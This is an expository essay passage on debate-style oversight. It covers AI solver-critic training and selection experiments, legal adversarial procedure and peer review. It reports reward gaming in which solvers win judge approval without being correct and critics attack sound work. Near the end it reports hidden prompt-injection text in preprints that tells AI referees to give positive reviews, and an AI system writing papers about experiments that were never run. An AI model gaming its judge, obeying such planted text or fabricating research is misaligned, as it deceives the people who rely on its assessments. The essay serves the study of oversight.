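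The solver improved even though its judge got worse, because training only needs correct solutions to earn more than wrong ones. Suppose the critic is so effective that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the solver's attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.125. Correct attempts earn 0.075 more than this on average and wrong ones 0.075 less, so training still favors the correct ones. If the critic wins almost every time, both kinds of solution earn close to nothing, and training has little reason to favor either. That could be why accuracy collapsed in Google DeepMind's work when the critic had no word limit.

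| | Google DeepMind | The other team |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Mostly easy for the model |
| Length of critiques | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Critic's reward | Only for rejection | Only for rejection |
| Last speaker | Critic, or solver in the version with a rebuttal | Critic |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose and stayed up | Rose |
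| Judge's verdicts | Much more stable than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, so it had little left to learn about solving them or criticising solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team artificially limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton's team also used more capable models and updated all of their parameters.

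Difficulty can't fully explain the difference, because Google DeepMind's critic came to dominate on hard problems too when it had no word limit. In the main version, which had a limit, the judge still performed well even though the critic spoke last and was rewarded only for rejection, the two features that the other team blamed. The word limit therefore probably explains a good part of the difference. The experiments differ in too many other ways to say how much, and the other team's published results come from a single run of each version.

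### Selecting the best of many samples

Training runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell which part of a debate produced the result. In 2026, instead of training a model, the research group Arcadia Alignment generated many arguments with a fixed model and selected the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which took over 52,000 calls and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange with a single "yes" or "no", and its probability of answering "yes" was the score.

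To apply pressure of strength *n*, draw *n* solutions at random from the pool of *N*, allowing repeats, and keep the one with the highest score. A solution ranked *r*, counting up from the worst, is then selected with probability

(*r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the chance of selecting the top-scoring solution rises from 2% to about 18%, while the chance of selecting one from the middle falls to about 0.03%. The same method can select the critiques that hurt the solver most, and solutions are then ranked by their scores after those critiques.

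The researchers used 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong, covering programming, abstract puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems picked solutions that the judge rated higher but were less often correct. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by 20 points. Adding a critic countered the judge hacking on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

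Longer debates might help only because they use more computation. To test this, Arcadia Alignment let the solver reason for longer instead. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on the proofs.

Selecting for the most damaging critiques or the best rebuttals made almost no difference to accuracy overall. It helped on five of the ten programming problems, where selection favored critics that could produce an input on which the program failed. In one of these problems, a walker starts at the center of a star and moves at random until it has visited every point, and the program must calculate the expected number of steps. In a weak critique, the critic tried a star with two arms of length one, calculated 6, and admitted that the program's formula also gave 6. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique,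 the critic calculated 4 for the same star and said that this proved the formula wrong, and the judge's probability fell to zero.

Both critiques gave the wrong number. The first step reaches one arm, and reaching the other takes 4 more steps on average, so the right answer is 5. The program was wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it relied on a false calculation that it had no chance to check in a one-word answer. Selection had favored a critique that looked decisive, and in this case the critique's conclusion happened to be correct.

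A follow-up analysis explains part of the null result. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one gave little further improvement, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Several critics may therefore help mainly by making the score less noisy, which doesn't require them to be especially good at winning.

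This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that a fixed critic did no better than none. This may be because selection is a much weaker pressure than training. During training, a solver can learn tricks that work on a fixed critic across every question, whereas selection can only choose, one question at a time, among solutions the original model was already likely to write. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method would miss such tricks, and its estimates were also too noisy to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic. The null result is a good reason to include a fixed critic as a comparison in future training runs, but it does little to justify leaving the critic untrained.

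### Training with the prover-estimator rules

None of these experiments used the protocols that come with proofs. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play prover-estimator debate, in which the prover splits a claim into subclaims and the estimator estimates how likely each one is to be true. The questions were about long stories, and a stronger model checked the subclaims.

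For each subclaim, the estimator received a penalty of (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is its estimate of the probability that the subclaim is true, and *y* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always outputs 50% receives a penalty of 0.25 on every subclaim. The prover received rewards for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct final answers.

Neither side learned much. The estimator's penalties fluctuated but did not steadily improve, and the smallest model's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%, even though it had access to the story, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The provers' average rewards were negative or close to zero, and the smallest prover barely changed from its starting point.

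Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that models will learn the intended behaviour, and that the failure wasn't only due to scale. The first conclusion is sound, and it fits the gap noted earlier in the theory, which proves that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to train one. The second is much less certain. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and unreliable checking among the likely causes, and the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. A prover that hardly changes during training hasn't responded to its incentives, so its failure is weak evidence of where those incentives would lead a more capable model. The experiment also couldn't test whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments, which is its main purpose, because the provers never learned to build a coherent argument that could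 hide a flaw.

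## Opposing parties in court

The parties to a legal dispute usually know the most about it, and each wants to win. Legal systems differ in how much they rely on the parties to bring out the facts.

In an *adversarial* procedure, the parties gather and present the evidence, and the judge decides based on what they present. The judge can rule evidence inadmissible but doesn't look for more. This is the tradition of English and American common law. In an *inquisitorial* procedure, the judge takes an active part in producing the evidence. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) associates this procedure with continental Europe, Japan and Latin America.

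Real courts don't separate the two systems this cleanly. Even in countries with an inquisitorial tradition, the parties to a civil case supply most of the evidence, and the judge mainly uses requests and questions to control what they present. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) makes this point, but then compares idealised versions of the two systems, as most economists who study the subject do.

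### Who loses when nobody can prove anything

A court has to reach a verdict even when the evidence doesn't settle the facts. The *burden of proof* determines which party must prove a fact, and therefore which party loses if nobody can. Garnett notes in *Demystifying the Burden of Proof in International Arbitration* that it may decide the whole case when evidence is scarce. Besides breaking ties, a well-placed burden means the judge can infer something from a party's failure to produce evidence.

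Suppose one document would settle a dispute, and it is equally likely to favour the claimant or the respondent. The claimant finds it 90% of the time and the respondent 30% of the time. Either party can hide the document but not forge it. A judge who investigates alone finds it 60% of the time, which is the average of the two rates, and guesses correctly in half of the remaining 40% of cases. That judge is therefore right in 60% + 20% = 80% of cases.

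The parties could do the searching instead. If neither produces the document, either it favours the claimant, who failed to find it (0.5 × 0.1, or 5% of all cases), or it favours the respondent, who failed to find it (0.5 × 0.7, or 35%). The judge should therefore rule against a claimant who has nothing to show, and will be wrong in only 5% of all cases. Putting the burden on the respondent would make the judge wrong in 35%, which is worse than investigating alone.

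*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) proves more generally that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof effectively. The working-paper version (Shin, 1996) attributes the advantage to increasing returns to a party's information. In the example, suppose the claimant always finds the document and the respondent finds it 20% of the time. The average is still 60%, but the judge is always right. If both parties find it 60% of the time, the judge learns nothing from silence, and the two procedures do equally well.

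All of this assumes that the judge knows which party is more likely to have the document and draws the right conclusion when it doesn't appear.

### Paying people to look for evidence

In the example, the parties' chances of finding the document were fixed. In practice, somebody has to search for it, and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked in *Advocates* how to pay for that work.

In one example, a court must decide whether to move a boundary north, move it south or leave it alone. There may be evidence for either move. If the court receives evidence for both moves or for neither, it leaves the boundary where it is. Searching for evidence for one of the moves costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. Nobody can see how hard an investigator works, so pay can depend only on the court's decision.

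A single investigator who receives a bonus if the boundary moves will search in one direction for a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching in both directions raises the chance only to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, because two successful searches cancel out. The second search costs 1 and adds 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 to make it worthwhile. The expected pay is then 0.48 × 12.5 = 6, for two searches that together cost 2. If each search succeeded more than half the time, the second would reduce the chance of a bonus, and no bonus would be large enough to make it worthwhile.

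Two advocates could instead each argue for one direction and receive a bonus only if the boundary moves that way. An advocate who searches wins with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so a bonus of 1/0.24, or about 4.17, is enough to cover the cost of searching. The expected pay for both advocates is 2, which equals the cost of their work.

Hiring a single investigator is expensive because searching for evidence for one side undermines searching for the other. An investigator who can hide evidence is also tempted to hide one of two conflicting findings to collect the bonus. But this argument assumes that pay depends on the outcome. A salaried judge whose career doesn't depend on which side wins may look for evidence on both sides out of professional duty, and an employer who can check the work itself needs advocates less.

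When opposing parties search for evidence, their interests also affect what reaches the court. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the neutrality of an ideal investigator. Their adversarial court uses each side's most favourable piece of evidence, while their inquisitorial court averages a sample. If five surveyors value a house at 240, 245, 250, 255 and 310 thousand pounds, the adversarial court takes the midpoint between the extremes, 275, and the inquisitorial court takes the average, 260. The one odd valuation therefore shifts the adversarial result more. Neither procedure is always better, since the parties may know where to find evidence that a neutral investigator would miss.

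### Testimony distorted at a price

So far the parties could hide evidence but not alter it. Emons and Fluet let them distort it at a cost. For example, an expert witness may charge more the further the testimony departs from the truth.

In their model, both parties know the damages that the defendant really owes. The judge knows only the average for such cases, say £10,000. Suppose it costs £1,000 to testify at all, and exaggerating by *d* thousand pounds costs a further *d*²/2 thousand. A plaintiff who is owed £13,000 will claim about £13,950 and spend about £450 on the exaggeration. The judge expects this and calculates the award from the claim, with both in thousands:

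award = claim − 1 + e<sup>−(claim − 11)</sup>.

The judge awards £13,000, which is the right amount. The plaintiff would still lose money by being honest, because the judge would also discount a claim of £13,000 and award only about £12,140. Being honest would save the plaintiff £450 but reduce the award by about £860.

At most one party testifies. If the true figure is well above the average, the plaintiff testifies and overstates it. If it is well below, the defendant testifies and understates it. If it is between £9,000 and £11,000, testifying isn't worth the expense, so both stay silent and the judge awards £10,000.

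In Kartik's model of costly lying, claims bunch together at the top of the scale. Here damages have no upper limit, so each claim corresponds to one true figure. Exaggerating wastes money but doesn't mislead a judge who knows what lying costs. If lying costs a plaintiff with a very large claim half the usual amount, and the judge doesn't know this, the plaintiff will exaggerate by almost £2,000 and the judge will deduct only about £1,000.

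The inquisitorial judge in this model decides whether to hear nobody, one party or both. If both testify, one overstates and the other understates, and the judge averages the two. This control is most useful when the judge cares very little about errors and so hears nobody, or cares very much and so always hears somebody. For a judge between these extremes, the adversarial procedure can do better, because the parties come forward only when the case is far enough from the average to justify the expense of testifying.

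### Cross-examination

In common-law trials, each side's lawyer may question the other side's witnesses. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", though he also warned that a lawyer can use it to make truth look false. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) model both effects in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*.

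In their model, the parties can again hide evidence but not forge it. Imagine 200 cases in which the plaintiff has shown one favourable document and the defendant has nothing to show. The plaintiff deserves to win 120 of them. In another 50, the plaintiff has disclosed everything, but the document happens to be misleading. In the other 30, the plaintiff is hiding a second document that would lose the case. Without questioning, the judge finds for all 200 plaintiffs and is wrong 80 times.

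The defendant's lawyer now asks questions that make 70% of the plaintiffs who are hiding something, and 30% of those who aren't, contradict themselves or seem evasive. This happens to 72 plaintiffs, 36 of whom deserve to win. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, and an even chance of deserving to win doesn't meet it, so the judge rules against all 72.

The even split results from the cross-examiner's choice of questions. To make as many plaintiffs as possible fail, the cross-examiner broadens the questions until a failure is only just enough to persuade the judge. The judge therefore makes exactly as many mistakes as before, but 36 of them now favour the defendant.

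*Re-examination* (or redirect examination) lets the plaintiff's own lawyer ask for the explanation that the cross-examiner deliberately avoided. Suppose 40 of the 72 plaintiffs can give a good explanation, and 24 of those 40 deserve to win. The judge will then find for these 40 after all.

| Plaintiffs who lose | Deserve to win (120) | Undeserving, hid nothing (50) | Undeserving, hid a document (30) | Wrong verdicts |
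|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Cross-examination only | 36 | 15 | 21 | 80 |
| With re-examination | 12 | 5 | 15 | 72 |

Re-examination saves the cases of six plaintiffs who were hiding a document, but also of many more who were honest. In the full model, the cross-examiner expects re-examination and so asks narrower questions from the start. For given evidence, the outcome is then as accurate as if a neutral judge had chosen from the same questions.

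The evidence isn't given, though, because the parties decide how hard to look for it. The defendant searches less, since cross-examination is a substitute for finding a document. The plaintiff searches less too, since a good document is less likely to win. Fluet and Lanzi give a numerical example:

| | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Plaintiffs hiding nothing who fail | Plaintiffs hiding evidence who fail | Correct verdicts |
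|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| With re-examination | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

A judge who saw all the evidence would be right 85% of the time, well above even the best of the three procedures. That procedure beats no questioning by only 0.6 points, and it loses this lead when Fluet and Lanzi change the available questions so that suspicion is easier to raise than to dispel. Accuracy is then 71.7% with cross-examination alone and 76.0% with re-examination, both below the 76.8% without questioning.

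The case for letting the questioned side reply is therefore stronger than the case for partisan questioning. The trained AI critics that spoke last had a similar advantage over the solvers they accused. Universities in the United States have argued over cross-examination in sexual assault hearings, and one proposal was to have a neutral examiner choose among the accused's questions. The model gives some support to this proposal, provided the examiner can question as skilfully as a lawyer.

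The judge in this model reasons perfectly and knows how often honest witnesses stumble. A jury that treated every stumble as proof of lying would make more mistakes than the table shows.

### How hard advocates search

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested the common claim that partisan lawyers investigate more thoroughly. They gave 104 first-year law students a case in which the question was whether a man acted in self-defence when he stabbed a friend who had knocked him down in a tavern. Each student could buy facts on five occasions, at a rising price, and then chose which to present.

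Half the students represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought were favourable.

| Average number of facts bought | 25% favourable | 50% favourable | 75% favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan, facing a partisan | 27.5 | 19.6 | 17.0 |
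| Partisan, facing a neutral | 24.5 | 22.4 | 19.5 |
| Neutral, facing a partisan | 21.5 | 23.6 | 22.5 |
| Neutral, facing a neutral | 19.0 | 21.6 | 23.5 |

Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when the facts were against them. When the facts were balanced or favourable, they had no reason to keep buying.

Partisans also presented almost nothing that hurt their own side. The researchers then combined the presentations into pairs. When the facts were split 25–75, two partisans together presented a split of roughly 36–64, because the side with fewer facts in its favor had collected more material. Two neutral students left the split unchanged. The researchers also paired a partisan with a neutral opponent, which they compared to German criminal courts at the time, and this pairing turned an even split into 60–40. No arrangement gave the judge significantly more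 distinct facts than another.

The shift towards the weaker side is useful if the first facts found are unrepresentative, since the losing advocate has a reason to keep looking. If they are representative, the shift makes a strong case look weaker than it is. The experiment can't show which happens more often, because the researchers kept the proportion of favourable facts the same however long a student searched. The experiment also had no judge whose verdicts could be right or wrong.

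In an earlier experiment, from 1972, the same team studied the people deciding. According to Guerra and colleagues, the team found that a judge's initial bias affected the verdict less when two people presented the facts for opposite sides than when one person presented them all.

### When the opponent has a clue

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two co-authors published an experiment in 2000 that compared the accuracy of adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. Guerra and colleagues summarise its design. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and knew a discrediting fact. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning and the referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee did all the investigating and treated the parties as witnesses.

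When only "Mr. Wrong" knew anything about the fact, the inquisitorial version revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When "Mr. Right" had a clue to the fact, the adversarial version did better on both measures.

This directly tests the condition that an opponent must have access to the facts. Mr. Right had a strong incentive to expose Mr. Wrong in both versions, but without the clue he didn't know what to ask. The clue didn't have to be proof, because he could bring out the rest of the facts through questioning.

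When the fact never came out, Shin's argument implies that an adversarial referee should do better, by drawing the right conclusion from the parties' silence. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that their referees did not reason this way, and that adversarial referees were more inclined to split the money equally. Guerra and colleagues report that a later analysis of the same data found the inquisitorial referees more accurate in these cases. Shin's result therefore describes what a judge could learn from opposing parties, but ordinary judges may need a legal rule on the burden of proof to learn it.

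Competition did better in a 2008 experiment by Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins. Guerra and colleagues report that competition led two expert witnesses to tell the truth, and that the people acting as jurors made better decisions as a result.

### Effects before the trial

A court's procedure also affects people who never receive a verdict. Guerra and colleagues studied this with 234 participants, mostly playing doctors and patients over many rounds. A doctor could pay to be careful, which lowered the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. After an injury worth 100 units, the doctor and patient could settle or go to court, where a computer acted as judge.

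In court, each side chose how much to spend. The side in the right (a careful doctor, or a careless doctor's patient) received a head start of 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one, to represent the judge's own investigation. The side with the higher total won.

| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per side, no chance to settle | 53.1 | 40.6 |
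| Average spending per side, after settlement talks failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Cases settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Careful doctors, no chance to settle | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Careful doctors, settlement possible | 50.2% | 56.8% |

The adversarial version led to more spending and more settlements, since both sides had reason to avoid a costly trial. Doctors took more care under the inquisitorial version, but the difference was significant only when they couldn't settle, and it was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the cost of care.

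Careful doctors also won more often in the inquisitorial version, but this is weak evidence about real judges, because the researchers built in an investigation that always favoured the side that was right and made it stronger in that version. Spending helped a party win directly, without uncovering any facts. The experiment is better evidence of how people respond to expensive trials than of which procedure finds the truth.

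### Perjury, disclosure and expert witnesses

Courts rely on punishment as well as rivalry. A witness who knowingly tells a material lie under oath commits perjury, which is a crime. In the damages model above, the threat of punishment raises the cost of distortion. Doubling that cost would halve both the exaggeration in large claims, from about £1,000 to £500, and what plaintiffs spend on it, from about £500 to £250.

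Perjury law does less to deter answers that are true but misleading. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered, truthfully, that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he'd had a personal account too. The US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that it was the questioner's job to notice the evasion and press for a proper answer. The law therefore relies on cross-examination to expose this kind of deception, and cross-examination works only if the questioner notices the evasion.

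Disclosure duties deal with withheld evidence more directly. American prosecutors must give the defence evidence that is favourable to the accused, and English civil courts ordinarily require parties to disclose documents that damage their own case. These duties give the opponent access to information of the kind Mr. Right lacked when he had no clue.

Compulsory disclosure stops people from hiding evidence, but it can also discourage them from looking for it. Fluet and Lanzi compare this trade-off to the effect of cross-examination. Suppose a farmer believes that a factory has polluted a well. The claim is worth £50,000 without a laboratory test. A test costs £2,000 and is equally likely to make the claim worth £80,000 or £20,000. If the farmer has to disclose the result, testing leaves the average value at £50,000, so the farmer has no reason to pay for it. Now suppose the farmer may hide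 a bad result, and the court, unable to tell whether there was a test, awards £40,000 when it sees no result. Testing then brings in £60,000 on average, before the cost of the test, compared with £40,000 without it, so the farmer will test. The court will see the result only if it is good, but that is still more than it would see under compulsory disclosure.

Expert witnesses are a particular worry because a party can shop around for a favourable opinion that the judge may be unable to assess. In England, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client, and the court can order both sides to share one expert. American federal judges must exclude expert testimony that doesn't rest on reliable methods, and may appoint their own experts. Sharing an expert saves money and removes the temptation to please a client, but it also means that no opposing expert is paid to find the shared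 expert's mistakes.

### When one side can spend more

Critics of adversarial procedure have long objected that the richer party wins. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial trials achieve any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they conclude that inquisitorial trials may still be better, because the state controls all the spending on investigation. In adversarial trials, a party's wealth limits its search for evidence, and the resulting inequalities may be large.

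In the earlier example of the single document, suppose the claimant becomes too poor to search properly and finds the document 30% of the time instead of 90%. If the burden of proof stays where it was, claimants who deserve to win will lose 70% of the time, up from 10%. Advocates with weak cases can also make the extra effort that Lind and colleagues saw only if they can pay for it.

One response is to pay for the weaker side's search, through legal aid or lawyers who take a share of the winnings. Another is to shift the burden of proof. If the respondent is a company that would find the document 90% of the time, the court can require the company to produce it, and will again be right in 95% of cases. Shifting the burden helps when one side has better access to the evidence, but not when neither side can afford to look.

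*Searching for evidence* (Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach, 2019) suggests restricting the number of issues. It considers a firm that wants approval for a merger and a regulator that has much less to gain from winning. The firm always searches every issue for evidence in its favour, and the regulator may search each one for evidence against the merger. The court rejects the merger only if the regulator produces more evidence than the firm.

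Suppose each search succeeds half the time, the court expects both sides to have searched everything, and winning is worth seven times the cost of a search to the regulator. With three issues, a full search gives the regulator a 34% chance of winning, which is worth the cost of about 2.4 searches (0.34 × 7). It would have to pay for three, so it does better by not searching. With two issues, its chance is 31%, which is worth the cost of about 2.2 searches. It only has to pay for two, so it takes part. The court gives up any evidence on the third issue, but it now hears from both sides on the other two.

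Giving the judge a larger role also makes the parties' money matter less, as it did in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues. But judges also have limited budgets, and a judge who has to investigate every case may have little time for each.

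## Authors and referees in science

A lawyer gets paid to find the weak points in the other side's case. In science, referees do most of this work, usually without pay. They assess papers in their own field before a journal or conference accepts them. The author wants the paper accepted, the referees look for faults, the author replies, and an editor decides.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe peer review in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. More than 8,000 referees assessed 9,122 papers without knowing who had written them. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews when its authors first saw them, and the authors had a week to reply. The referees then discussed the paper, and an area chair, who does much of an editor's work, recommended a decision. The conference accepted about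 a quarter of the papers and paid none of the people who assessed them.

Acceptance can matter a great deal to an author, but a referee gains very little by catching a fatal error and loses very little by missing one, so peer review is not a zero-sum contest. In some of the AI debates described earlier, a critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution, and it learned to attack sound work. Most referees have no such motive, except perhaps when a paper threatens their own results, but they also have little reason to spend a weekend looking for a flaw.

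### Planting errors to see who finds them

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* was about to publish, added eight errors, and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who responded found two of the errors on average, and 16% found none. *The Peer Review Process* notes that no referee found more than five. Hiding the authors' names from some referees and requiring some to sign their reports made no difference to how many errors they found.

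Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2008 using three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 referees assessed each paper, and on average they found 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors.

An editor normally has more than one report. If each of three referees independently had a 25% chance of noticing any given error, together they would find

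1 − 0.75³ = 58%

of them, or between four and five out of eight. Real referees would probably find fewer, because some errors are easier to see than others and all three would tend to report the same ones.

These counts make referees look a little worse than they are, because a referee who has found one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the other seven. But *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports a result that is harder to excuse. In a study that used an invented manuscript, 68% of referees failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. A careful reading of the paper is enough to notice this, without a laboratory or access to the data, so low effort or lack of skill must explain part of the failure. Both are plausible, since most referees work "without training or reward", in the words of *Four Proposals to Help Improve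 the Medical Research Literature*.

Other claims are hard to check even for a diligent referee. If a paper reports that 60 of 100 patients recovered, the referee usually can't tell whether those patients existed. At the time of the decision, such a claim is close to cheap talk, although an author later caught inventing data may lose their career.

### Two committees, one paper

Planting errors in papers tests whether referees notice known faults, while NeurIPS has tested whether the verdict on a paper depends on who reads it. In 2021 the organisers copied a random 10% of submissions and gave each copy to a separate committee, without telling the committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues report the results for 882 papers.

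| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

(The 580 include 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.)

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would disagree on 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so the real committees agreed more often than chance, but not by a large margin. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In the first experiment of this kind, in 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%.

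The two committees would not have agreed more by being more selective. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three papers were on both lists.

Probably little of this disagreement was about errors. The conference accepted a copied paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. It rejected only four papers under that exception, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The other split decisions may have involved some errors that nobody caught, but most look like disagreements about how good or interesting the work was.

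Authors also disagree about which papers are better. When an author had one paper accepted and another rejected, they ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same papers also disagreed about a third of the time. The claimant with five documents knew the right award, and an opponent could force its disclosure. But when the question is whether a paper is important, it isn't clear that either side is hiding the answer.

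A rejected author can also try again elsewhere, which a losing litigant mostly can't. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. If each new attempt had that chance, an author would have a 48% chance of getting the paper accepted within four more tries. This figure is only illustrative, since a really bad paper has a lower chance than the average rejected paper. Still, an author who keeps submitting in effect selects the most favourable judge, much as the solvers in the sampling experiments benefited from selecting the solution the judge liked best.

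### What the author's reply changes

In the NeurIPS data, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before the authors replied to 0.586 after the replies and the discussion among referees. If the replies had cleared up a lot of misunderstandings, two committees reading the same paper should have moved closer together than that.

This is indirect evidence. The authors answered each committee separately, and many individual scores could have moved without changing the correlation. Yang Gao and colleagues looked at the scores themselves in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019), using reviews from a large conference on language processing. They found that replies had a marginal effect, mainly on borderline papers, and that referees' final scores depended mostly on their own first scores and those of the other referees. (Journals may be different, because authors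 there often have months to run new experiments.)

More referees would probably do more than more discussion. If referees' errors are independent, doubling the size of each committee would raise the correlation to

2 × 0.575 / (1 + 0.575) = 0.73.

That is a far bigger improvement than the replies and discussion produced, though it would also double the amount of unpaid work.

One reason replies achieve so little may be that the referee both raises objections and helps to decide whether the author has met them. In court, a lawyer who cross-examines a witness doesn't also vote on whether the witness gave a good answer. Referees also get no reward for admitting that an objection was mistaken.

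### Opponents who agree on a test first

Scientists who disagree can criticise each other in print for decades, each explaining away the other's experiments. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted an alternative called *adversarial collaboration*, in which the opponents design a study together and write down beforehand which results would count against each of them.

The Cogitate Consortium did this with two theories of consciousness and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Suppose someone looks at a picture of a face for a second and a half. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Its supporters predicted a burst of activity there when the face appears and another when it disappears. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly towards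 the back of the brain, and its supporters predicted that areas there would stay active and synchronised for as long as the face is visible.

Laboratories committed to neither theory then recorded the brain activity of 256 people. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture was shown, but the sustained synchronisation didn't appear. The second burst at the front was mostly missing. Both theories therefore failed on predictions that their own supporters had chosen.

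A judge who could only name a winner would have had trouble reporting this result. The agreement also made each side's predictions much harder to reinterpret, because everyone had decided what the evidence would mean before knowing whom it would favour. Neither camp abandoned its theory, though, so the dispute remained unsettled. The project took years, so editors could hardly demand something similar for every paper. Such projects also need opponents who can agree on a test.

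### AI on both sides

Authors and referees both now use AI. The best evidence that it can help referees comes from a randomised trial at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (2025), by Nitya Thakkar and colleagues, describes a system that read referees' draft reports and pointed out vague comments, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. The trial covered more than 20,000 reviews. Of the referees who received feedback, 27% revised their reports, adding 80 words on average, and readers who didn't know which version was which tended to prefer the revised one.

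The AI in this trial commented on the referee's work and had no say in the verdict. The trial didn't test whether referees caught more real errors. A longer and more specific review is probably more useful to an author, but it can still be wrong.

When referees let AI write their reviews, authors can try to manipulate the AI. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* reported finding 17 preprints (papers posted online before review), from 14 institutions, that contained hidden instructions to AI referees, such as to give only positive comments. The authors had used white text or tiny type so that people wouldn't notice the instructions. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy referees who break the rules by using AI. *Are We There Yet?* (2024), by Rui Ye and colleagues, suggests that such tricks could work. In its experiments, hidden text raised an AI referee's average score from a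 little over 5 out of 10 to about 8.

An editor can deal with the crudest version by searching for invisible text, and newer models may ignore such text. A paper whose visible text is misleading is harder to deal with. For *BadScientist*, Fengqing Jiang and colleagues (2025) had an AI system write papers about experiments nobody had run. The system used tactics such as reporting implausibly large improvements, choosing weak methods for comparison and adding impressive-looking statistics. AI referees accepted up to 82% of the papers, depending on the tactics. They often noted that something looked suspicious but still gave the paper a passing score.

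The models in that experiment are now old, so the 82% figure is a poor guide to current ones. The mismatch between comments and scores is more interesting. The judge had a reason for doubt and didn't act on it, as in the earlier debates where a judge received a correct objection to a program and approved the program anyway.

Human referees have also let machine-written papers through. SCIgen, a program that students wrote long before modern language models, strings together scientific-sounding nonsense, and *The Peer Review Process* reports that some of its output got into peer-reviewed publications. In 2025 the company Sakana AI, with the organisers' permission, submitted three papers written entirely by its AI system to a workshop at ICLR. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. The system had really run the experiments in that paper, and workshops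 have lower standards than the main conference. Still, the result shows that human referees couldn't be relied on to reject a paper just because no person had done the work.

### Judging research that nobody has done yet

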